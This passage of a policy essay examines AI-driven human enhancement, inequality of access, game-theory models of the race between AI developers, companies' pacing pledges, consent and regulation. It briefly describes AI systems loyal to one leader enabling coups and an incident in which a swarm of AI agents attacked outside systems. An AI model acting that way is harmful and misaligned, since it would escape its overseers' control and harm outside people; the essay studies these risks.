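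Nobody sells a brain implant for enhancement, so any price is a guess. In 2023, Neuralink expected each operation to cost it about $10,500 and insurers to pay about $40,000, according to Becker's Spine Review's *The costs behind Elon Musk's Neuralink clinical trials*. Insurers might pay that for a paralysed patient, but probably not for a healthy person. Musk wants to lower the cost through mass production and almost fully automated surgery, as Medical Design & Development's *Musk Says Neuralink Will Begin ‘High-Volume’ Production of Brain Implants* reports. Neuralink's plans have been optimistic before. In 2023 it intended to do 117 operations by the end of 2026, but by late November 2026 a little over 30 people had its implant.

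### What changes when AI supplies the enhancement

Several companies now compete to screen embryos, so parents who dislike one company can go to another. But if only one company's AI could design a treatment that made adults much more intelligent, that company could set the price and choose its customers. It could sell first to its investors or a friendly government, or keep the treatment for its own staff.

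How long a company stayed the only supplier would depend partly on the returns to research (r). Suppose the company is six months ahead of its nearest rival and its software takes 12 months to double in efficiency for the first time. Its software is then about 1.4 times as efficient as the rival's. If r is 1.5, the fourth doubling takes six months, so the same lead makes its software twice as efficient as the rival's. If r is 0.7, the fourth doubling takes 29 months, and the advantage shrinks to about 15 percent. Rapid self-improvement would therefore favour a single supplier, unless rivals could copy its methods or steal its software.

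Torres (2026), in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, asks who would be allowed to merge with a superintelligence and who would own the computers that ran the merged minds. Torres is sure that technology billionaires would keep everyone else out, and cites their gated communities and bunkers as evidence. This evidence is weak, because people who live behind gates still make their fortunes by selling to the public. The question about who owns the computers is better, because an uploaded mind would need its host's computers to exist and couldn't leave the way a customer can leave a phone company. Even if the host admitted everyone, it would have more power over them than any employer or landlord has today.

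A lead in AI could also bring political power. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check by doing those people's jobs, particularly if it were loyal to one leader or if only a small group could use the best systems. Enhancement could prolong such a group's rule. Many dictatorships have weakened or ended when the dictator died, and a ruler who no longer aged might hold power indefinitely.

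Cheap AI could also reduce the market value of human intelligence. Parents who choose an embryo for its IQ are betting that employers will still pay for human thinking when the child grows up. If AI made all the important discoveries, enhanced people would no longer produce the shared benefit in the invented example. People might still compete with each other, as chess players care about their rankings even though programs beat them all, and everyone would then again be paying 5 for a benefit of 3.

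This would also weaken Buchanan's reason for expecting enhancements to spread. Governments and employers gain from educating people as long as they need skilled workers. In a 2025 essay series, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the loss of that motive "the intelligence curse", by analogy with oil states whose governments can live on the revenue and neglect their citizens. Voters could still demand access to enhancement, but they would have less economic power to press for it.

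On the other hand, AI might make enhancement very cheap. If the cost in the example fell from 5 to 2, enhancing everyone would leave each person 1 point better off even without any discoveries. A pill that cost a few dollars to make would be much easier to share than brain surgery. This is a better argument for faster AI than the hope that today's expensive methods will gradually spread.

### Whether an early launch would serve the old, the sick and the poor

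Bostrom argues that the worst off have the most to gain from an early launch of superintelligence. He includes the poor as well as the old and the sick, because people whose lives are harder now have less to lose. Poor countries have younger populations, but Bostrom thinks people there still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore favour an earlier date than his main calculations give.

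Bostrom rejects one argument for a later launch, which holds that about seventy years makes a full life, so the old have already had theirs and a risky launch mainly threatens the young. One of his reasons is a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of them would have given up at most a month of a remaining year in return for excellent health, so they clearly still valued their time.

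His argument is about when superintelligence should arrive, and he does not say who would benefit. Suppose a sick woman in a poor country has a 10 percent chance of dying each year until she is treated. If the treatment reaches her five years after superintelligence is launched, she has a 59 percent chance of living to receive it. If it reaches her after fifteen years, because rich countries get it first, her chance is 21 percent. A ten-year pause before the launch would reduce her chance just as much, but it could also make the launch safer, which a ten-year wait behind richer patients would not.

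Past treatments have often reached the poor late. Combinations of drugs made HIV a manageable infection in rich countries from 1996. At the end of 2003, about 100,000 of the more than 4 million people in sub-Saharan Africa who needed these drugs were taking them. The number taking them rose quickly once generic manufacturers cut the price and foreign donors paid for treatment. By the end of 2021, fewer than one person in ten in low-income countries had received a COVID-19 vaccine. Malaria still kills around 600,000 people a year, although doctors know how to prevent and treat it.

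A superintelligence might widen access to enhancement by making treatments almost free and running the clinics. Whether it did would depend on what its owners, or the system itself, chose. The poor would face the risk of catastrophe as soon as it was launched, but nobody has guaranteed them a share of the benefits. An early launch would be much easier to justify on their behalf if the developers had first made binding commitments to supply them with treatments.

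### Ways to share the gains

Public funding, the obvious remedy for unequal access, suits some enhancements better than others. If an enhancement is mostly positional, meaning that it helps people mainly by putting them ahead of others, paying for everyone to have it moves the cost to taxpayers without making the population better off. A government should tax such an enhancement or leave it alone, and spend its money on enhancements with large shared benefits.

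Embryo selection for IQ would be a poor first step towards narrowing the gap. Providing it for all of the roughly 3.6 million births in the United States each year, at $55,000 each, would cost about $200 billion a year and raise IQ by a few points at best. Iodised salt, which prevents iodine deficiency, costs a few cents per person a year. Children in places with severe deficiency score roughly 7 to 13 IQ points lower than other children. Preventing such losses is treatment rather than enhancement, but it would narrow the gap far more.

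Price rules could help where a company withholds something that costs it almost nothing to provide. A reader of *The practical guide to superbabies* objects that customers who pay Herasight $20,000 get no IQ prediction, though the extra cost of calculating one is probably close to zero. The reader suggests giving them an older predictor and charging more for the newest one. Regulators could require this without removing the company's reason to improve its product. In 2011, Buchanan and two colleagues proposed an international institute for important inventions that spread too slowly. It would offer prizes and, as a last resort, license production without the patent holder's consent. But if an enhancement method existed only inside a company's AI, a patent licence would be of little use, and the institute would need access to the system or its designs.

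Shared ownership would deal with the source of the inequality more directly. Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, and a government could do the same with shares in AI companies. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a related "windfall clause" in 2020, under which companies would promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Either scheme would help people pay for enhancement but wouldn't give them a say in who received it, since a public fund with a tenth of the shares could lose every vote. The public could control supply only with enough voting power or a legal right to the treatments. A national fund would also leave out most of the world, including most of the people Bostrom expects to gain from speed.

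A government could also delay private sales until a public programme was ready to offer the enhancement to everyone who wanted it. This would stop the first buyers from turning a head start into a lasting lead, and it fits Benson-Tilsen's worry about powerful minorities. Delaying a purely positional enhancement would do little harm, but delaying a drug that slowed ageing would lead to deaths. Rich people could also travel to countries without such a rule, as many already do for fertility treatment. A delay would therefore work best for enhancements that give a large competitive advantage and little medical benefit, and if many countries adopted it together.

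All these remedies require a government that can make AI companies obey. A company that had used its lead to gain political power could ignore a price rule or refuse to hand over its shares. Governments would therefore have to put the rules in place while several companies were still competing.

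## Why developers race, and who has the right to decide

The fifth premise also includes the claim that the people who would build self-improving AI are entitled to decide whether to go ahead. Many of them say they would prefer to go more slowly but can't while their rivals carry on. The strength of this excuse depends on how dangerous the technology is and on what the rivals would do if one developer stopped.

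### A game between two developers

People often call the race a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but if both do so, they end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Conitzer checked the comparison with a simple model in which two players, who could be companies or countries, each choose whether to start full recursive self-improvement. A player who starts it gets a benefit worth 1 and causes expected damage *d*, which both players suffer equally. A player who holds back gets no benefit from the other's AI.

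If the damage from each project is added together, a player who builds alone gets 1 − *d* and the other gets −*d*. If both build, each gets 1 − 2*d*, and if neither does, each gets 0. The table gives one player's result for three values of *d*. In the last row, a second project adds no further damage.

| | Both build | Only this player builds | Only the other builds | Neither builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
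| *d* = 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| *d* = 3/4 | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 |
| *d* = 3/2 | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |
| *d* = 3/2, damage does not add up | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |

In the first three rows, building changes a player's result by 1 − *d* whatever the other does, so a player does better by building whenever *d* is below 1. But when *d* is above 1/2, both players end up worse off if they both build than if neither does. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma only when *d* is between 1/2 and 1.

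At *d* = 1/4, both players gain from building and neither would want a pause. At *d* = 3/4, both would gain from a pause, but either could gain 1/4 by breaking it, so the agreement needs inspections and penalties. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty must exceed 1/2. At *d* = 3/2, building hurts the builder, so players who know how large *d* is will hold back without a treaty.

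Developers disagree about that, and the most optimistic one can decide for everyone. Suppose *d* really is 3/2, and each of five companies has a 20 percent chance of wrongly estimating that it is below 1. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one company builds is 67 percent. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the "unilateralist's curse" in 2016.

The last row applies if self-improving AI either always ends in catastrophe or never does, no matter who builds it. Each player then does better by doing what its rival does. If the rival is going to build, the player will suffer the damage anyway and may as well get the benefit. The two stable outcomes are that both build or that neither does, and both players prefer the second. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt. Conitzer thinks this game is closer to the argument people sometimes give for going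 ahead, that the other side will do it anyway.

An agreement in this game mainly has to reassure each player that the rival will hold back. If the rival builds with probability *p*, holding back gives −3*p*/2 on average and building gives −1/2, so holding back is better when *p* is below one in three. For other values of *d* above 1, the limit is 1 − 1/*d*, so the players need less trust as the danger grows. If *d* were 10, a player should hold back unless the rival was more than 90 percent likely to build.

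Conitzer expects the truth to lie between these extremes. If two projects each have an independent 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 36 percent, close to the 40 percent sum. If both projects train their models by the same flawed method, the combined chance could be nearer 20 percent.

He compares the last game to two neighbours who like candles and share a duplex that may be extremely flammable. If it is, a candle lit by either neighbour will burn down the whole building. Each might reason that their own candles add no risk if the other is lighting candles anyway. He thinks people would get into this situation only out of habit, because they had always lit tiny candles and kept lighting candles when the shops began to sell only huge ones. AI companies have similarly got used to everyone pushing ahead.

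The game leaves out everyone except the two developers. At *d* = 1/4, each developer gains 1/2 when both build, while a bystander who suffers the same damage but gets none of the benefit loses 1/2. So an agreement that suits both developers may still be unfair to other people.

### Whether self-improving AI is inevitable

Clune believes the benefits of self-improving AI will outweigh its risks, but he also has an argument for people who are less sure. He thinks humanity will build it in any case, so the best thing he can do is help make it safe, and he wants talented people who care about safety to work on it.

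That follows only if careful people reduce the risk by more than they raise it by speeding up development. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent and falls by a tenth with each year of safety research. A careful new company finds methods that cut the risk by one percentage point, but the extra competition leads everyone to launch a year sooner, which adds two points. The founders would have raised the risk by one point overall, even if they were right that somebody would build the technology anyway.

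"Inevitable" can also mean that something will happen eventually or that it will happen soon, and only the second would make choices over the next few years pointless. Anthropic says that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable, despite having strong commercial reasons to say otherwise. People have held back from other technologies, such as human cloning. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and thirty years later there is no credible report of a cloned person. But cloning a person gives nobody a military or commercial lead, so biological weapons are a closer comparison. A 1972 treaty banned them without providing for inspections, and the Soviet Union went on to run an enormous secret programme. A ban can hold for decades, but it is weak if nobody checks compliance and breaking it could bring an advantage.

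Belief in inevitability can also be self-fulfilling. In the last row of the table, each developer is certain that the other will build, so both build, although neither would have done so if they had expected the other to hold back.

Jacob Coxon reached the opposite conclusion to Clune's. After three years of research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, he resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of racing to self-improving superintelligence. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, he wrote that OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were trying to reach superintelligence first because they trusted no rival to be as careful. He asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions.

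Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. He feared that it would, because people under pressure to race have to cut corners, and he thought its worries about OpenAI and China were sometimes excessive. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares there would have vested, though he still owned equity in OpenAI. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) notes that sceptics see such warnings as a way to make AI products seem all-powerful. Coxon's decision to give up the shares is good evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't show that his fears were justified.

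Two of his colleagues who stayed gave more useful evidence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10 percent. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he said the company is trying its best but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said more senior employees are more worried. He said companies keep building because they face commercial pressure and fear less responsible competitors.

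Clune could reply that if everyone who worries resigns, only people who don't worry will be left to build the AI. That is a serious drawback of resigning, and one departure barely slows a large company. Coxon's resignation could matter more by changing what people expect of each other. His posts reached over 100 million people overnight, and Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed them while announcing a bill to ban superintelligence.

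Staff can also press for a slowdown without leaving. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes a passage from it asking for government support for an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

### What the companies have promised

Anthropic's founders also hoped to make the industry safer by taking part in it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive calls this a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy a successful company's good safety practices to attract the same staff and customers. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up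 the whole field. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also draws others into a race to superintelligence, and that it could set its safety example from second place.

Competition has already changed what Anthropic promises. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that in February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to stop training at a certain level of capability unless it could be sure the AI would be safe. An executive explained that making such a promise alone made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company kept its existing safeguards and began to publish overall risk assessments.

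In June, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing the most advanced AI development. It expected to use that option if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Several well-funded laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who judges. Anthropic warned that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever secretly continued could take the lead. It acknowledged that it could pause alone immediately, but thought this would mostly change which company was ahead.

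In September, Amodei went further and called for the industry to slow down (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei, 2026). His reasons were AI's growing role in building AI and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him, and that Altman promised evaluators the same access. Mowshowitz says evaluators have not in practice received everything employees can see, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

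Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the acceleration has happened or if the company expects it. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it had met this threshold. It based the judgement on its overall rate of progress and what it expects of future models, not on what current models have done. However, METR had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. In an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic describes "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, as central to its business. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company also warns investors there that it will lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement.

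On 30 November, Anthropic CEO Amodei announced a "speed limit". The company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, and the wait may grow, The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports. Amodei wants a law that might require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, and he has delayed the main training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks.

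A fixed wait between models has a larger effect as research speeds up. If a company finishes a model every 40 days and each one helps to build the next, a 14-day wait makes the cycle about a third longer, while a 90-day wait more than triples it. However fast the AI becomes, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year and a 90-day wait allows four. If each generation has a 99 percent chance of keeping its intended aims, the chance that those aims remain intact is about 77 percent after 26 generations and 96 percent after four. The limit is imperfect because older models can keep working during the wait, and somebody has to decide when an updated model counts as a new one.

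OpenAI's position contains a similar tension. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist says the company directs its research towards self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. But he also thinks no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He thinks the best argument for speed is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend against dangerous AI. He hopes it will become common for laboratories to slow down voluntarily until auditors, governments or international bodies can enforce shared safety standards. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* adds that he wants regulators to make companies publish their progress towards self-improvement.

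OpenAI has sometimes held back. In August it paused reinforcement-learning training and kept its largest planned run on hold, although Nolan reports that it began to train a much more powerful model the same week. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short in alignment tests. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. A company can therefore give up a planned release without collapsing. But withholding a model from customers doesn't prevent a company from using it for research, the use that matters for self-improvement. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's safety framework lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a risky system without comparable safeguards. If every company had such a clause, one careless developer could lead the rest to loosen their rules.

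### Consent to a risk that everyone shares

A person with ALS must consent before a surgeon implants Neuralink's device. Doctors and researchers have treated such consent as essential since the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which judges wrote after trying Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners. Someone who thinks the implant is too dangerous can refuse it, but nobody could opt out of the risks if a developer built superintelligence.

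Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. Societies don't normally demand such consent. Drivers, for example, put pedestrians at risk without asking them. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2003 that it can be fair to expose someone to a risk if the risk is part of a system of risk-taking that also benefits them. A pedestrian might be hit by a car, but also benefits from ambulances and deliveries. On this view, developers would need to show that the people they put at risk will share the gains, and nobody has guaranteed this.

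The size of the risk also matters. In 2001, Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested that an industry should not expose any member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. Hubinger's estimate of over 10 percent in a decade comes to at least 1 percent a year, about a hundred times that limit. Bostrom could answer that AI, unlike a chemical plant, offers the public a cure for ageing. That may be a reason for the public to accept a higher limit, but it does not entitle developers to set one themselves.

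Compensation can sometimes make up for a lack of consent, because a company that must pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Amodei wants any new law to leave this ordinary liability in place. But the threat of lawsuits does least to prevent the worst outcomes, because a company can't lose more than it owns and no court could collect damages after an extinction.

A ban would also affect people without their consent. A 75-year-old man might accept a 20 percent risk of death for a chance of living another thousand years, and a ban would take that chance away. But he can consent only for himself, and a launch would endanger everyone else.

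Since people can't each consent, the decision has to be collective. A national referendum would at least let people vote directly, but most leading developers are American, and Americans make up only about 4 percent of the world's population. A legislature can question experts and change a law that turns out badly, though it also answers only to its own voters. Treaties cover more countries, but a government has little claim to speak for citizens who can't vote it out. Children and future generations have no vote under any of these methods.

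Developers should also need broader agreement for steps that nobody can undo. A national law could reasonably be enough to let them automate more of the research while people can still stop it. Starting an irreversible process would need something closer to the solid majority of humanity that Häggström has in mind. No existing institution can give that permission, which is a reason for companies to wait rather than go ahead without it.

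### What people say they want

In October 2025, a public statement signed by many leading AI researchers called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and "strong public buy-in". The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organised the statement, also polled 2,000 American adults. Of these, 64 percent thought nobody should develop superintelligence, either ever or until it was proven safe and controllable, while 5 percent wanted development to go as fast as possible. Earlier that year, 60 percent of British adults in a YouGov poll paid for by the campaign group ControlAI supported a ban on AI smarter than humans.

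Both sponsors wanted restrictions, and few of the people polled can have studied the subject. More of them would probably have supported speed if the question had mentioned cures for cancer and ageing, and fewer might have if it had mentioned Hubinger's estimate. Still, a majority this large is hard to explain by wording alone, and it undermines any claim that the public has quietly accepted the race.

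People are also wary of enhancement. When the Pew Research Center surveyed about 10,000 American adults in 2021, 56 percent thought widespread use of brain chips to improve thinking would be bad for society, and 13 percent thought it would be good. In a 2018 Pew survey, 72 percent accepted changing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease it would have at birth, but only 19 percent accepted doing so to make a baby more intelligent.

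People might still use a technology they wouldn't recommend. In a 2023 study, Michelle Meyer and colleagues asked Americans to imagine that they were already having IVF and could screen or edit their embryos safely and for free. To improve their child's chances of attending a top college, 38 percent would probably use screening and 28 percent editing. Parents may be in a similar position to AI companies, because a parent who would prefer that nobody enhanced their children may not want their own child to be the only one who isn't enhanced.

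These polls also weaken the case for using self-improving AI to speed up human enhancement. Most people seem to want treatments for disease, but far fewer support enhancement that goes beyond treatment. A government that justified the risk by pointing to better minds would be taking a risk most voters reject for a benefit many of them don't want.

### Laws and talks on self-improving AI

No federal law in the United States limits recursive self-improvement. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but leaves them free to automate their research. Besides the waiting period, Amodei's November proposal would require risk assessments, evaluators inside companies, and independent tests, and would give the government authority to block unsafe models.

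Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a stricter bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence sets safety rules. Casar said it would also stop AI from developing new AI "instead of humans", according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

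The bill covers more than what most researchers call superintelligence. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, its definition includes any AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains. A system about as able as the best human scientists in every field would probably qualify, so the ban could also rule out the "country of geniuses" that Amodei expects to cure most diseases. Lawmakers who wanted to allow such systems but still ban superintelligence would need a narrower definition, but developers might then go right up to its limit.

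*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) explained that the bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won both houses and take control in January 2027. President Trump would still have to sign any law, and he told the United Nations in September that the United States would "only encourage superintelligence". He has also told officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which supports steps such as embedded evaluators, is about AI in general.

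Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would want a pause that included everyone. The answer matters because there are two reasons to build in Conitzer's game. One is that a rival won't stop, which only an agreement with the rival can change. The other is that the benefit is large enough to outweigh the damage, which is a reason to build even if the rival stops.

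An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai concludes that the kind of pause Anthropic described would need both the United States and China to take part. In September 2026 the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November and said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. China said in its account of the meeting that AI should stay under human control. Neither government has promised to limit self-improvement or to let the other inspect its data centres. The incident channel could still help in the version of the game where each side mainly needs reassurance.

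### Stricter rules for embryos and brains

Governments have been much quicker to restrict some kinds of enhancement. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, a court sent him to prison for three years. In 2020, Françoise Baylis and colleagues reviewed policies in 106 countries. They found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with possible exceptions, and that none expressly allowed it. The US Congress prevents the FDA from considering applications for trials of such pregnancies.

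| Activity | Main rules in December 2026 | Whose agreement is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research in the United States | Company policies, with some duties to publish and report | The company's |
| Germline editing | Bans in most countries with a policy on it | Nobody's is enough where there is a ban |
| Choosing embryos by predicted IQ | Little regulation in the United States; British clinics may not do it | The parents', where it is legal |
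| Brain implants | Regulators must approve trials and sales | The patient's, the regulator's and an ethics committee's |
| Neural data | Laws in a few places, and international guidance | The user's, where such laws apply |

In many countries, implants for healthy people would have to meet the safety standards for medical devices. The European Union puts devices that stimulate the brain through the skull in its strictest class, even if the seller claims no medical purpose. Rules for brain data are newer. In 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ordered the headset maker Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from a former senator. Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024.

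In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*, the first global standard on the subject. It calls for explicit consent and strong protection of neural data, and advises against using neurotechnology on children for anything but treatment. It also warns employers against using the technology to monitor workers' productivity. The recommendation is not legally binding, but governments can use it as a model for their own laws.

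National rules are less effective when people can go elsewhere. British clinics are not allowed to select embryos by polygenic score, but in 2025 the *Guardian* reported that some patients were obtaining their embryos' genetic data and sending it to Herasight in the United States. A developer could also move to avoid one country's limits on AI, though large data centres are harder to move than a data file.

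These rules seem to be stricter about the smaller danger. A doctor who edits one embryo can go to prison, mainly because of the harm this might do to one child and that child's descendants. A company can let AI take over the design of its successors under a policy that the company wrote and can rewrite, even though some of its own staff think this might kill everyone. One explanation is that the harm to an edited child is easy to imagine and to blame on someone. Another is that countries don't fear falling behind a neighbour that has edited a few babies. If enhancement started to give countries a large economic or military lead, the bans on germline editing might come under the same pressure as the companies' promises.

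### Trying to list the conditions for going ahead

Most of these proposals assume that someone can say when self-improvement would be safe enough. The FAR.AI working group that Conitzer joined in October tried to work this out. Its leader wanted a list of specific, achievable conditions, and the organisers hoped for steps that people could act on. Members were sceptical from the start and asked for assurances that nobody had rigged the exercise to produce a particular answer. After two sessions they had a long spreadsheet of conditions and thought that several would probably have to hold at once.

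A long list of conditions like this can amount to a ban. If ten independent conditions each have an 80 percent chance of being met by some date, the chance that all ten will be met is only about 11 percent. A ban might be the right result, but a government that adopted such a list should know that it may be choosing one. It would also have to say who decides whether each condition is met. An inspector can check whether a company has fixed its known security flaws, but nobody knows how to check whether researchers deeply understand alignment, which was also on the list.

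The group also struggled to say what the conditions applied to. Its members asked whether a process still counts as recursive self-improvement if people only supply more chips, or only approve each step. Lawmakers have to answer the same question, because if they ban AI that develops new AI "instead of humans", a company might comply by paying someone to approve proposals they can't understand.

Conitzer found the easier conditions, such as better computer security, unsatisfying. He would first want a clear way to think about what self-improvement might lead to, since the working group's members had been picturing very different outcomes. His condition is the hardest to write into law, but a legislature could start with a weaker version that requires developers to state publicly which outcomes they expect and how they would recognise the others. The working group could not have given anyone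 permission even if it had agreed on everything, because its members were unelected guests at a nonprofit's event.
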